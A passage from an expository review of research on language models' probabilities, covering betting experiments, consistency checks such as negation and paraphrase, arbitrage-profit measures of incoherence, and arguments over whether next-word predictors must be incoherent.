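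Asking a model what costs it uses is a poor alternative to inferring them. The costs the models reported for each problem predicted 24% to 58% of their ordinary decisions, while the costs the researchers inferred predicted 61% to 82%.

These inferences depend on how closely the stated probabilities match the ones the model acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues found that adding random noise to the stated probabilities barely changed the results, but a constant bias would be harder to detect. If a model always stated four times the odds it acted on, the inferred cost ratio would be a quarter of the true one and would fit the model's decisions just as well.

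### Whether the model understands the bet

A bet is also uninformative if the model misunderstands it, as early models often did. Tang and Kejriwal (2022), in *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, tested BERT and three related models, all smaller predecessors of today's chatbots. These models reliably chose favourable bets only after extra training on bets with the same structure. When the structure changed, their performance fell by more than 25% on average but stayed above chance.

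Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tried something close to de Finetti's method on three models from 2024. They asked each model 187 questions about causation and, after each answer, asked for fair betting odds that the answer was correct. The prompt explained that another person could either bet a dollar at those odds or make the model bet a dollar against them. The models seem to have used different conventions for odds. Mistral Large 2 nearly always gave odds above 1:1, while GPT-4 Turbo never did. Odds of 1:3 can mean a probability of 25% or 75%, depending on which side the first number refers to, so Pawitan and Holmes inverted all odds below 1:1 to make the answers comparable.

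GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 on 55% of the questions, and on 81% when the prompt was shorter. On a yes-or-no question, even odds imply that the model had no reason to prefer its answer to the opposite one. Yet when asked to reconsider the answers it had given even odds, it kept 96% of them. Pawitan and Holmes think that GPT-4o misunderstood the request for odds, perhaps because they had told it to be brief. It may have taken "fair" odds to mean "equal" odds.

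### Bets on forecasting questions

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, compared models' forecasts with the models' bets on the same events. They took 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All had opened after the models' training data ended, and each had at least 100 forecasters.

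The researchers tested five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral) and two from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They measured each model's belief in two ways. They asked it for a probability, and they asked it to answer T or F and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. They then gave the model an imaginary $100 and a market price for each event, and asked it to place a bet.

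In one version, the prompt told the model to maximize a linear utility function, which means maximizing its average winnings. A model with a credence of 0.554 in the revenue question, facing a price of 0.454, should put the whole $100 on Yes. In another version, the utility function was logarithmic, so that losses hurt more than equal gains help. If p is the model's credence and m is the price, and p is higher, the best share of its money to bet on Yes is

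(p − m) / (1 − m)

With the same numbers, this is 0.100/0.546, or about $18.30. The two versions give different stakes but always the same side. A model should bet on Yes if its credence is above the price and on No if its credence is below the price.

To check that the models could do this, Pal and colleagues had them bet on a fair coin with heads priced at 0.25 or 0.75. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed exactly the right bet in every version, and all the others except Gemma at least chose the right side. The models got these results despite an error in the prompt, which gave $13.30 instead of $40 as the best bet on No for someone with a credence of 0.15 in Yes facing a price of 0.25.

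The models did much worse on the Metaculus questions. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its measured belief favoured, whichever utility function the prompt specified and however the researchers measured belief. The GPT models bet against their measured beliefs more often than not. But each model chose the same side under both utility functions around 85% to 90% of the time. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models' actions are consistent with each other but not with their beliefs.

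This pattern could also arise because the model's estimate changed between prompts. The betting prompt told the model to first estimate the probability itself, but the researchers didn't record that estimate. They compared the bet with a number from an earlier prompt. Suppose a model said 0.42 when asked for a forecast, then reconsidered and reached 0.50 when asked to bet. At a price of 0.454 it should bet on Yes, but the researchers would count this as a bet against its belief. Such mismatches are especially likely when the model's credence is close to the price.

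Small random changes can't explain why the GPT models were wrong more than half the time, since even random betting would match the measured belief on about half the questions. Something must have pushed their bets in a particular direction, possibly the prompt. The published prompt contains a worked example of a bet on Yes but none of a bet on No. A model that imitated the example would bet on Yes under both utility functions whatever its forecasts, so its bets would agree perfectly. High agreement between bets under the two utility functions therefore doesn't show that a belief was guiding them.

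Seeing the market price could also have changed the models' degrees of belief. A sensible forecaster who learns that a large crowd disagrees with her will usually move partway towards the crowd's view. That would make her bet less, but it wouldn't normally make her switch sides.

Pal and colleagues also measured how far each bet was from the best one. Under logarithmic utility, most models were further from it on average than a model that never bet would be. But a model that chooses the right side can still do worse on this measure than one that never bets if it bets too much. A model with a credence of 0.50 should bet about $8.40 at a price of 0.454. If it copies the $18.30 from the example, it will be $9.90 away from the best bet, whereas a model that doesn't bet will be $8.40 away.

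The experiment shows that, for these models, a forecast from one conversation is a poor guide to a bet in another, but not that a model had a single credence and bet against it. Pal and colleagues accept that some of the inconsistencies may come from poor ways of measuring confidence. It would help to record the estimate the model makes just before betting, and to reword half the questions so that Yes and No swap places.

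### Coding contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* describes an experiment in which researchers offered models a series of nine contracts, each to write a piece of Python code. A correct program earned an imaginary $1, and an incorrect one lost $1. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and found out whether it had succeeded. The researchers ran 512 of these series for each model. They drew half the tasks from a set the models could solve and half from a set they couldn't, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

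The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Reasoning models had to answer without thinking first, because they could otherwise have solved the task before deciding whether to take it. All the models were overconfident and continued to predict success more than half the time even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to be selective. By the fifth contract, it was accepting only about half the time, although its stated probabilities had fallen much less. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its average profit stayed near zero.

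The researchers tested whether each model's choices fitted its stated probabilities by looking for a probability above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. They let this threshold depend on how much money the model had made so far. The thresholds correctly classified nearly all the decisions. This is some evidence that the models used their stated probabilities, but it is weaker for a model that accepted almost every contract, because a threshold of zero would correctly classify nearly all of that model's decisions whatever probabilities it gave.

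The researchers then used the thresholds to work out a utility function for each model. At the threshold, the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If t is the threshold when the model has w dollars, and u(w) is the value of having w dollars, then

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no money accepts contracts that win or lose a dollar only when its stated probability of winning is above 0.7. Setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 gives 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.33. Losing a dollar is therefore about 2.33 times as bad for this model as gaining one is good. All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

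The researchers also report that every model's utility increased with money, as it should for a rational agent. However, their method guarantees this result. The equation can be rearranged as

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − t) / t) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

so if one extra dollar has a positive value, the next one must too, for any threshold between 0 and 1. The real test was whether the models had stable thresholds.

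The apparent risk aversion could also result from inflated stated probabilities. Suppose that whenever a model writes 70%, the credence that guides its choice is 50%, and it cares only about its average profit. It will accept contracts when its stated probability is above 70%, just like the risk-averse model. An observer who treated its stated probabilities as its credences would conclude that it was both overconfident and risk-averse, which is what the researchers found for every model. Real overconfidence and real caution together would look the same. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models were often more cautious when a decision was described as a bet, though this effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they tested.

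The models may also have looked more consistent because they gave the probability and the decision in a single reply, with the probability first. A model that has just written "90%" may accept the contract partly because it wrote that number. Yamin, Tang and colleagues found a similar effect in their medical experiment. When they added GPT-5's own probability estimate to the prompt, the share of its decisions that fitted a single set of costs rose from 75% to 100% at the high reasoning setting.

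This could explain why the contract experiment gave a more favourable result than the Metaculus one. Models may act on a probability they have just written down but fail to act on one they gave in a separate conversation. Pal and colleagues therefore suggest asking models to state their beliefs before they act. That might make a model's behaviour more predictable, but it wouldn't show what credence, if any, would have guided its choice without the prompt.

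### Stakes in a fictional market

A model can also express confidence through the size of its bets, without giving a probability. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested this in a pilot study whose hypotheses were registered before the experiment began. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three other models, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, predicted whether each answer would be correct. They saw the questions and a short description of each of the six models, but not the models' names.

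In half the runs, the predictors just said Yes or No. In the other half, they also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, at even odds. They started with a million coins and were told to finish with as many as possible. The predictors answered four rounds of 25 questions and learned their results after each round.

Betting made little difference to overall accuracy. The predictors were right 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% when they didn't, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if betting had no effect. But larger bets were much more likely to be right:

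| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Some of this pattern probably arose because the predictors had more coins to bet in later rounds, when they were also more accurate. They couldn't bet more in a round than they had, so with 150 predictions per round, their average bet in the first round could be at most about 6,700 coins. By the start of the fourth round they had 4.3 million coins on average, enough for about 29,000 per prediction. Their accuracy rose from 75.3% to 87.2% over the same period. Bets would therefore have tended to be larger when the predictors were more accurate, even if they had set their stakes at random within each round.

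Timing can't explain how often the largest bets won, however. The highest accuracy any predictor achieved in any round of betting was 89.3%. At that rate, about 18 of the 170 largest bets would have lost, but only two did. The predictors must have used information about the questions or the models answering them to choose their largest bets.

Turning a stake into a credence is harder. A predictor maximizing only its average winnings should have bet close to 100,000 coins on each of its ten surest predictions in the first round, and almost nothing on the others. Its stakes would then show which ten predictions it was surest of, but little else. The actual predictors spread their coins more evenly, so their stakes reflected caution as well as confidence. A bet of 20,000 coins could come from a bold predictor that was fairly sure or a cautious one that was almost certain.

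Todasco notes that the study did very little to convince the predictors that LLMCoin mattered. Their largest bets were still highly informative, so a model's bets can carry information about its confidence even when nobody pays it. But the predictors never stated probabilities, so the study can't show whether their bets were more informative than their answers to a direct question would have been.

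## Testing answers to paraphrased, negated and logically linked questions

Inferring a model's credence from a bet requires an assumption about the model's preferences. Consistency checks avoid that assumption because they compare the probabilities a model gives in answer to different questions. Each check consists of a set of logically related questions and a rule that the answers must obey. If a model gives a 60% probability of rain tomorrow in one conversation and a 60% probability of a dry day in another, we can tell that at least one of the numbers is wrong without knowing tomorrow's weather.

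### The rules

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used ten rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Five of them can each be stated in a sentence. The examples for the first three come from Filbry, Melo and Gal's *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which asked Gemini 2.5 Pro each question in a separate chat.

- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. Gemini gave 3% to at least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% to the death toll reaching four figures.
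- **Negation:** the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. Gemini gave 35% to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and 88% to there being none, a total of 123%.
- **Consequence:** if one event can't happen without another, it can't be more probable. Gemini gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and 80% to Russia controlling at least 75% of it.
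- **And:** two events can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely of them is to happen at all. If rain has a probability of 0.7 and strong wind 0.6, "rain and wind" can be at most 0.6. It must also be at least 0.3, because dry weather has a probability of only 0.3 and so can account for at most half of the 0.6 for wind.
- **Or:** the probability that at least one of two events happens can't be lower than that of the likelier event, or higher than the sum of the two. With the same numbers, "rain or wind" must lie between 0.7 and 1.

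Two other rules require exact totals. The probabilities of "rain and wind" and "rain or wind" must add up to the same total as the probabilities of rain and of wind. A model that gave 0.4 to "rain and wind" and 0.8 to "rain or wind" would be within both of the ranges above, but its answers would add up to 1.2 instead of 1.3. The probability of "rain or wind" must also equal the probability of rain plus the probability of wind without rain. The remaining three rules involve conditional probabilities, such as the probability of wind if it rains.

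A model that ignored the questions and always answered 50% would satisfy all the rules described so far except the last. It would break that one by giving 50% each to rain, to wind without rain, and to "rain or wind". Paleka and colleagues warn that a bad forecaster can pass a single check this way, but expect that only a forecaster with a consistent picture of the world could pass many different checks.

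### What can spoil a check

A paraphrase can change the question. A judge can block a rule while a case continues and never strike it down, so "Will federal courts block the USPS mail-in ballot restrictions?" and "Will federal courts strike down the USPS mail-in ballot restrictions?" are different questions, though Filbry and colleagues treat them as equivalent. Gemini's answers of 30% for "block" and 35% for "strike down" therefore don't break the paraphrase rule, but they may break the consequence rule if striking down a rule is one way of blocking it. One negation has a similar flaw. It pairs Elon Musk being removed as chief executive of Tesla before 2027 with Musk still holding the job on January 1, 2027. If Musk resigned, neither would be true, so the two probabilities could reasonably add up to less than 100%.

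One statement may imply another only under a hidden assumption. For example, if at least half the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, it follows that Asia has at least 3 billion people only if the world has at least 6 billion. Paleka and colleagues used this example in their instructions to the model that screened their questions.

Answers can also vary at random. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked four early models each question five times, and answers near 50% varied most. Suppose a model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The sum of its answers to a question and its negation will differ from 100% by 10 points or more about 16% of the time, even if the answers are coherent on average. The simplest control is to ask the identical question twice and measure how far apart the answers are.

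Rounding can make coherent credences look incoherent. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.12 in each of two events that can't both happen, and so 0.24 in "one or the other". If it rounds to the nearest 5%, its answers will be 10%, 10% and 25%. Nearly all the answers that Filbry and colleagues print are multiples of 5%, and they count any deviation from a rule, however small, as a violation.

### Measuring incoherence by profit

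Counting violations treats probabilities of 50% and 51% for an event and its negation as no better than 35% and 88%. Arbitrage profit measures the size of the violation, but only if bets are limited in size, because at fixed prices a bettor could make unlimited profit from any incoherence by raising the stakes.

Paleka and colleagues solve this by treating a model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated dealer that adjusts its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to b gains log b − log a dollars if the event happens and log(1 − b) − log(1 − a) if it doesn't, so each further move of the same size in the same direction earns less. The arbitrage profit is the most a trader could be sure of making whatever happens.

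For an event with a stated probability of p whose negation has a stated probability of q, the profit is

−2 log( √(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q) )

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the first price and gains 11.7 cents on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 cents on the second. The profit is about 1 cent either way.

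Paleka and colleagues based their threshold on this case, which is like giving the Republicans and the Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. They count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 for an event and its negation pass, because the profit is only about 0.0001.

The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the correct total by 0.1, but they produce a profit of about 0.057, more than five times as much. This seems right, since 1% and 11% are very different forecasts, while 50% and 60% are fairly similar.

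Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, keep the prices fixed and limit the total stake to one unit. They find the best set of bets with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to linear constraints. Let p₁ to pₙ be the stated probabilities of n events, and b₁ to bₙ the stakes on them, with a negative stake meaning that the trader sells the bet. In any given outcome, the trader's profit is

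b₁ × (M₁ − p₁) + b₂ × (M₂ − p₂) + … + bₙ × (Mₙ − pₙ)

where each M is 1 if that event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The program chooses the stakes that make the worst possible outcome as profitable as it can be. Because it searches every combination of bets, it detects any incoherence among the answers, including kinds that none of the ten rules would catch.

In one case, a model had to forecast a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. It gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but come to only 0.7833. A trader can buy bets that pay a third of a unit on each of the narrower ranges for a total of 0.2611, and sell a bet that pays the same amount on the wide range for 0.2722. As with the bets on rain and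 snow, the payouts cancel, so the trader keeps the difference of 0.0111 whatever happens.

Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual finds the coherent set of forecasts closest to the model's answers, measured by the largest change to any one answer. In the example, raising both of the smaller probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the large one by 0.0111 makes the total correct, and no smaller adjustment would. A profit of 0.2 therefore means that any coherent set of forecasts differs from at least one of the model's answers by at least 20 percentage points.

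The dual also gives a limit on the incoherence that rounding can cause. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding moves each answer by at most 0.00005 and can't create a profit larger than that. For a model that rounded to the nearest 5%, the limit would be 0.025.

The two versions of arbitrage profit aren't comparable. Probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation give a profit of 0.01 in the first version and 0.05 in the second.

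### Results from 2024

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England on a random day in 2025. The models made the same systematic errors as people. When an event was split into parts, the probabilities they gave the parts tended to add up to more than the probability they gave the whole.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models pulled all their answers towards 50%, as one theory says people do. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are 0.2 for rain, 0.3 for wind without rain, and 0.5 for "rain or wind". If it moves each of them a sixth of the way towards 0.5, it will answer 0.25, 0.33 and 0.5. The two parts then add up to 0.58, which is more than the whole. The same model would pass every negation check, because 0.2 and 0.8 would become 0.25 and 0.75, which still add up to 1. Pulling answers towards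 50% can't explain the stock market example above, where the parts added up to less than the whole. Larger models made smaller errors than smaller ones from the same family, but none was fully coherent.

Paleka and colleagues ran a much larger test in December 2024. They collected 242 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that had been settled between May and August of that year. They also had GPT-4o write questions from news articles. Most questions written from an article about an event have the answer "yes", so GPT-4o also produced variants with the names changed. For example, a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China could become one about Ford in the United States. Another model with internet access looked up the answers and got fewer than 5% wrong. The researchers used 1,000 of these generated questions.

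GPT-4o then wrote the negations, paraphrases and combinations. For checks that needed two or more starting questions, a model scored 2,000 combinations for relevance and the researchers kept the 200 that scored highest. This avoided questions such as whether SpaceX would be worth $200 billion if Sri Lanka's rice production grew by 40%. Another model call rejected sets of questions that didn't have the intended logical relation. The forecasting models answered every question separately, so they couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

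The researchers tested eight models, most of them both with and without written reasoning before the answer. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed each check, and how each check's average arbitrage profit correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
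|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "And" plus "or" equals the sum of both events | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "Or" equals one event plus the rest of the other | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional, two events | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
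| Conditional, three events | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence (conditional) | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

o1-mini failed the paraphrase check about as often as the negation check, so the word "not" doesn't seem to have been its main problem. It may have been sensitive to wording in general, or its answers may have varied at random. For questions near 50%, random variation with a standard deviation of about 13 points would be enough to produce a failure rate of 58% on negation. Paleka and colleagues left measuring each model's variation to later work, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

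The correlations with accuracy differ widely between checks. The researchers compared at most 15 forecasters, several of which were the same model with and without reasoning. In a sample of 15, a correlation weaker than about 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the negative values probably mean little. The correlations for the first two conditional checks are more convincing because they were high on both sets of questions.

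Hedging may explain part of this pattern. A forecaster that stays close to 50% is inaccurate, but it passes the negation, paraphrase and "or" checks. It fails the first two conditional checks and the check on "or" as the sum of two parts, the three checks that correlated best with accuracy on the news questions. The "and" check doesn't fit this explanation, because it correlated fairly well with accuracy even though a forecaster that always said 50% would pass it.

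Arbitrage profit over all ten checks combined correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on news questions. Paleka and colleagues also used a second measure of incoherence, based on whether a violation was larger than the sampling error of someone who had simulated the world 400 times, and its correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. The models' error rates on a college-level knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Coherence therefore predicted accuracy somewhat better than general ability did, but the researchers accept that part of the link exists because better models are both more coherent and more accurate.

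Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that will be settled by the end of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it failed 49% of the negation checks and 37% of the paraphrase checks. Most benchmarks lose their value if the answers leak into a model's training data, but these questions had no answers yet in 2024. Developers could still train a model to pass the checks, so the researchers suggest keeping part of any future version secret.

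### Making a forecaster more coherent

If incoherent models forecast worse, correcting the incoherence might improve their forecasts. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, since for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set will get a better total score whatever happens. In Paleka and colleagues' version of arbitrage profit, the trader's final prices are such a coherent set, and the profit is the guaranteed improvement in the total logarithmic score.

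Paleka and colleagues used this idea to build ArbitrageForecaster on top of GPT-4o mini. For each question, the system generates one or more logically related questions, gets the model's answers to all of them, and works out the prices a trader would move them to. It then reports the adjusted probability for the original question. The researchers could also apply the procedure to its own output, up to four times. Using all ten rules takes 49 model calls per question, and repeating that to a depth of four would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they tested only a few.

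Adjusting for negation made the model fail far fewer negation checks but do worse on several other measures. At the greatest depth, its failure rate on negation checks for the news questions fell from 43% to 9%. However, its failure rate on the "and" check rose from 20% to 65%, and its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the total score for all the related questions. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. A trader would move these to 0.62 and 0.38. If the event happens, the forecast for the negation improves more than the forecast for the event worsens, so the total score improves. But ArbitrageForecaster reports only the forecast for the event, which has fallen from 0.8 to 0.62. If GPT-4o mini's answers to negated questions were less accurate than its answers to the originals, combining the two would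 make the reported forecasts worse.

The other adjustments did somewhat better. Using paraphrases improved the Brier score to 0.175 but made little difference to most of the other checks. Using the expected evidence rule four times in a row improved the score to 0.173 and lowered the average arbitrage profit on all ten checks, though the model failed the negation check more often. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or performance on checks it wasn't designed for. The gains might come from averaging several answers, or from considering related questions, rather than from coherence itself. To test the second possibility, they suggest comparing the method with a model that considers the same related questions in its written reasoning before it answers.

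### Newer models and stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar published their tests in September 2026. They picked 50 trading days from late 2025 and two stocks for each day. Each prompt gave a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days but not its name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The models gave a probability for each event in a separate session, as if each question came from a different user.

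They mostly used GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with public weights, partly because it had seemed especially coherent in early trials. The average arbitrage profit against it was 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. These errors are small, but the average is about 40 times what rounding could produce.

The 15 models they compared included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding can't explain the highest figure, because even rounding to the nearest 10% couldn't produce a profit above 0.05. Brier scores covered a much narrower range, from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The more coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

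The Brier scores fall in a narrow range partly because of the task. Part of the expected Brier score depends only on how uncertain the event is. Nobody can predict daily stock returns well, so that part is large, and it is the same for every model. Arbitrage profit has no such floor, since a model can always bring it to zero by answering coherently. This makes it useful for telling models apart. Of the 105 pairs of models, Andrews and Sarkar found a statistically clear difference in arbitrage profit for 101, but in Brier score for only 32.

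Incoherence rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Adding questions to a set cannot lower the arbitrage profit, because the trader gets more bets to choose from. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets with the same number of questions, some more closely linked than others. The more closely linked sets still had higher profits, by about 0.001 for sets involving two stocks and 0.002 for those involving two days.

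Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of the questions, and averaging the runs reduced the profit only modestly.

Irrelevant remarks made the model less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note to the prompt, written as if by the person asking for the forecast. The arbitrage profit rose when the note said "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or mentioned a phone battery at 70%. It rose most with a note saying that the person felt optimistic and with another saying that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

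The last of these notes shows how a remark can cause incoherence. The person expressed the same gut feeling about every event, including events that exclude each other. Suppose a model would otherwise give 0.4 to a rise and 0.6 to no rise. If it moves each answer a third of the way towards 0.7, it will say 0.5 and 0.63, which add up to 1.13. Each adjustment might look reasonable on its own, and someone who saw only one of the conversations couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

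Relevant information could also make the model less coherent. GPT-OSS-120B became slightly less coherent when the prompt included the company's name, and much less coherent when it also included a recent headline. Telling the model to count how many past returns fell in each range, and to start from those proportions, made it less coherent too. It became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar did the counting themselves and put the results in the prompt.

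### Asking the questions together

Putting all 14 events in a single prompt almost eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced it. Asking about pairs of less closely related events made the model less coherent than asking about each event separately.

Filbry and colleagues found a similar effect in October 2026 with questions about politics, business and technology. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on ten sets of questions for each of three rules: paraphrase, negation and consequence. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models violated the rule in more than half the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions one after another in the same chat, Gemini violated the rules in three of the 30 sets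 and Gemma in one.

The violation rates for separate chats are probably too high, since some of the questions weren't equivalent and even the smallest deviation counted. A set for the consequence rule also contained six questions, such as whether Nvidia's share price would close below $150, $140 and so on down to $100, and a single answer out of order made the whole set count as a violation. But some violations were large. Gemini's two answers about Taiwan added up to 123%, and Qwen gave a 30% chance that Nvidia would close below $140 but a 60% chance that it would close below $130.

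Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no lasting representation of their beliefs that is shared across all their conversations. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish because a model might have such a representation and still give answers that depend on how a question is worded.

Consistent answers within a single chat are weak evidence of a stable credence. After answering 35% to the Taiwan question, Gemini can answer the negated question just by subtracting from 100. If the negated question had come first and Gemini had answered 88%, the same method would have given a 12% chance of a blockade. Both chats would be coherent, but their probabilities for a blockade would differ by 23 points. A better test would ask the questions in different orders in separate chats and check whether the model gives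 the same probabilities.

### Whether a next-word predictor must be incoherent

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that the way language models work makes incoherence unavoidable. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) point out that a model divides a total probability of 1 among all the strings of text it could produce. A sentence and its negation are only two of these strings, so their probabilities add up to less than 1, but coherence requires the probabilities of a proposition and its negation to add up to 1.

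This is a good reason not to treat the probability of a string as a credence, but it doesn't show that a model's stated probabilities must be incoherent. If the string "It will rain" has a probability of 0.0010 and "It will not rain" has 0.0005, the model can still output 60% when asked for the probability of rain and 40% for no rain. Rescaling the two string probabilities to add up to 1, as Hofweber and colleagues do with assent and dissent, gives two thirds for rain and one third for no rain.

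The philosopher Simon Goldstein's argument applies directly to stated probabilities. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, imagines a model that is unsure how likely two events are, where the events can't both happen. It divides its confidence among three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Model's confidence | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
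| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. Goldstein assumes that the model's next-token probabilities match its confidence in the hypotheses, so that when someone asks how likely A is, "30%" has a probability of 0.4, and "10%" and "20%" have 0.3 each. If the model always writes the most probable answer, it will say 30% for A and 40% for B. It will also say 30% for "A or B", because the second and third hypotheses both give that answer and their combined probability is 0.6.

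If the model bets at these odds on tickets worth $100, it will pay $70 in total for a ticket on A and a ticket on B, sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happens. Picking answers at random according to their probabilities doesn't help, because the model will then sometimes give contradictory answers even to the same question.

A person with the same uncertainty could avoid the problem by averaging over the hypotheses, weighting each by her confidence in it. She would then say 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are coherent. Goldstein claims that a next-word predictor picks the most likely answer when it should take an average.

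However, a language model could calculate the average before it writes the number, either internally or in written reasoning, and then give "21%" a next-token probability close to 1. Predicting the next word doesn't require the probability of writing "30%" to equal the model's confidence that the chance is 30%. Goldstein says his result requires a model that spreads its probability over several hypotheses, with less than half on the most likely one, and he argues that training pushes models towards this kind of uncertainty. He also accepts that a model may be able to avoid the problem within a single conversation, as GPT-OSS-120B did when it saw all 14 events at once.

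The repeated runs in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment test Goldstein's explanation for separate conversations. Their software picked each of GPT-OSS-120B's tokens at random, according to its probability. If the answers to a question had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, as in Goldstein's example, five runs would all give the same answer only about 1.5% of the time. The actual figure was 95%, so the model was usually almost certain to give one particular number.

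Goldstein also assumes that a model's token probabilities are consistent across questions about related propositions, which he calls semantic coherence. If such a model was almost certain to answer 30% for A and 40% for B, it would also be almost certain to answer 70% for "A or B", so its stated probabilities would be coherent. GPT-OSS-120B's stated probabilities were incoherent even after averaging over five runs, so its token probabilities must have lacked semantic coherence. Goldstein was right that a model like this would give incoherent answers across separate conversations, but his argument doesn't explain why GPT-OSS-120B did. The large differences between the 15 models also suggest that next-word prediction alone doesn't determine how incoherent a model is.

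## Testing conditional forecasts and responses to new evidence

The checks that best predicted forecasting accuracy in Paleka and colleagues' experiment involved conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a recession given that interest rates fall. These checks are also the easiest to misread, because "the probability of Q given P" can mean at least four things, and a model that answers in one sense may fail a check written for another.

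### Four readings of "given"

Suppose an analyst wants the probability of a recession next year given that the central bank sharply cuts interest rates this spring. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the economy is already weak. The bank will cut rates sharply with probability 0.8 if the economy is weak and 0.05 if it is sound. After a cut, the chance of a recession is 0.7 in a weak economy and 0.2 in a sound one. Her credence in a cut is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.20. Her credence in a cut followed by a recession is 0.16 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.2, or 0.12.

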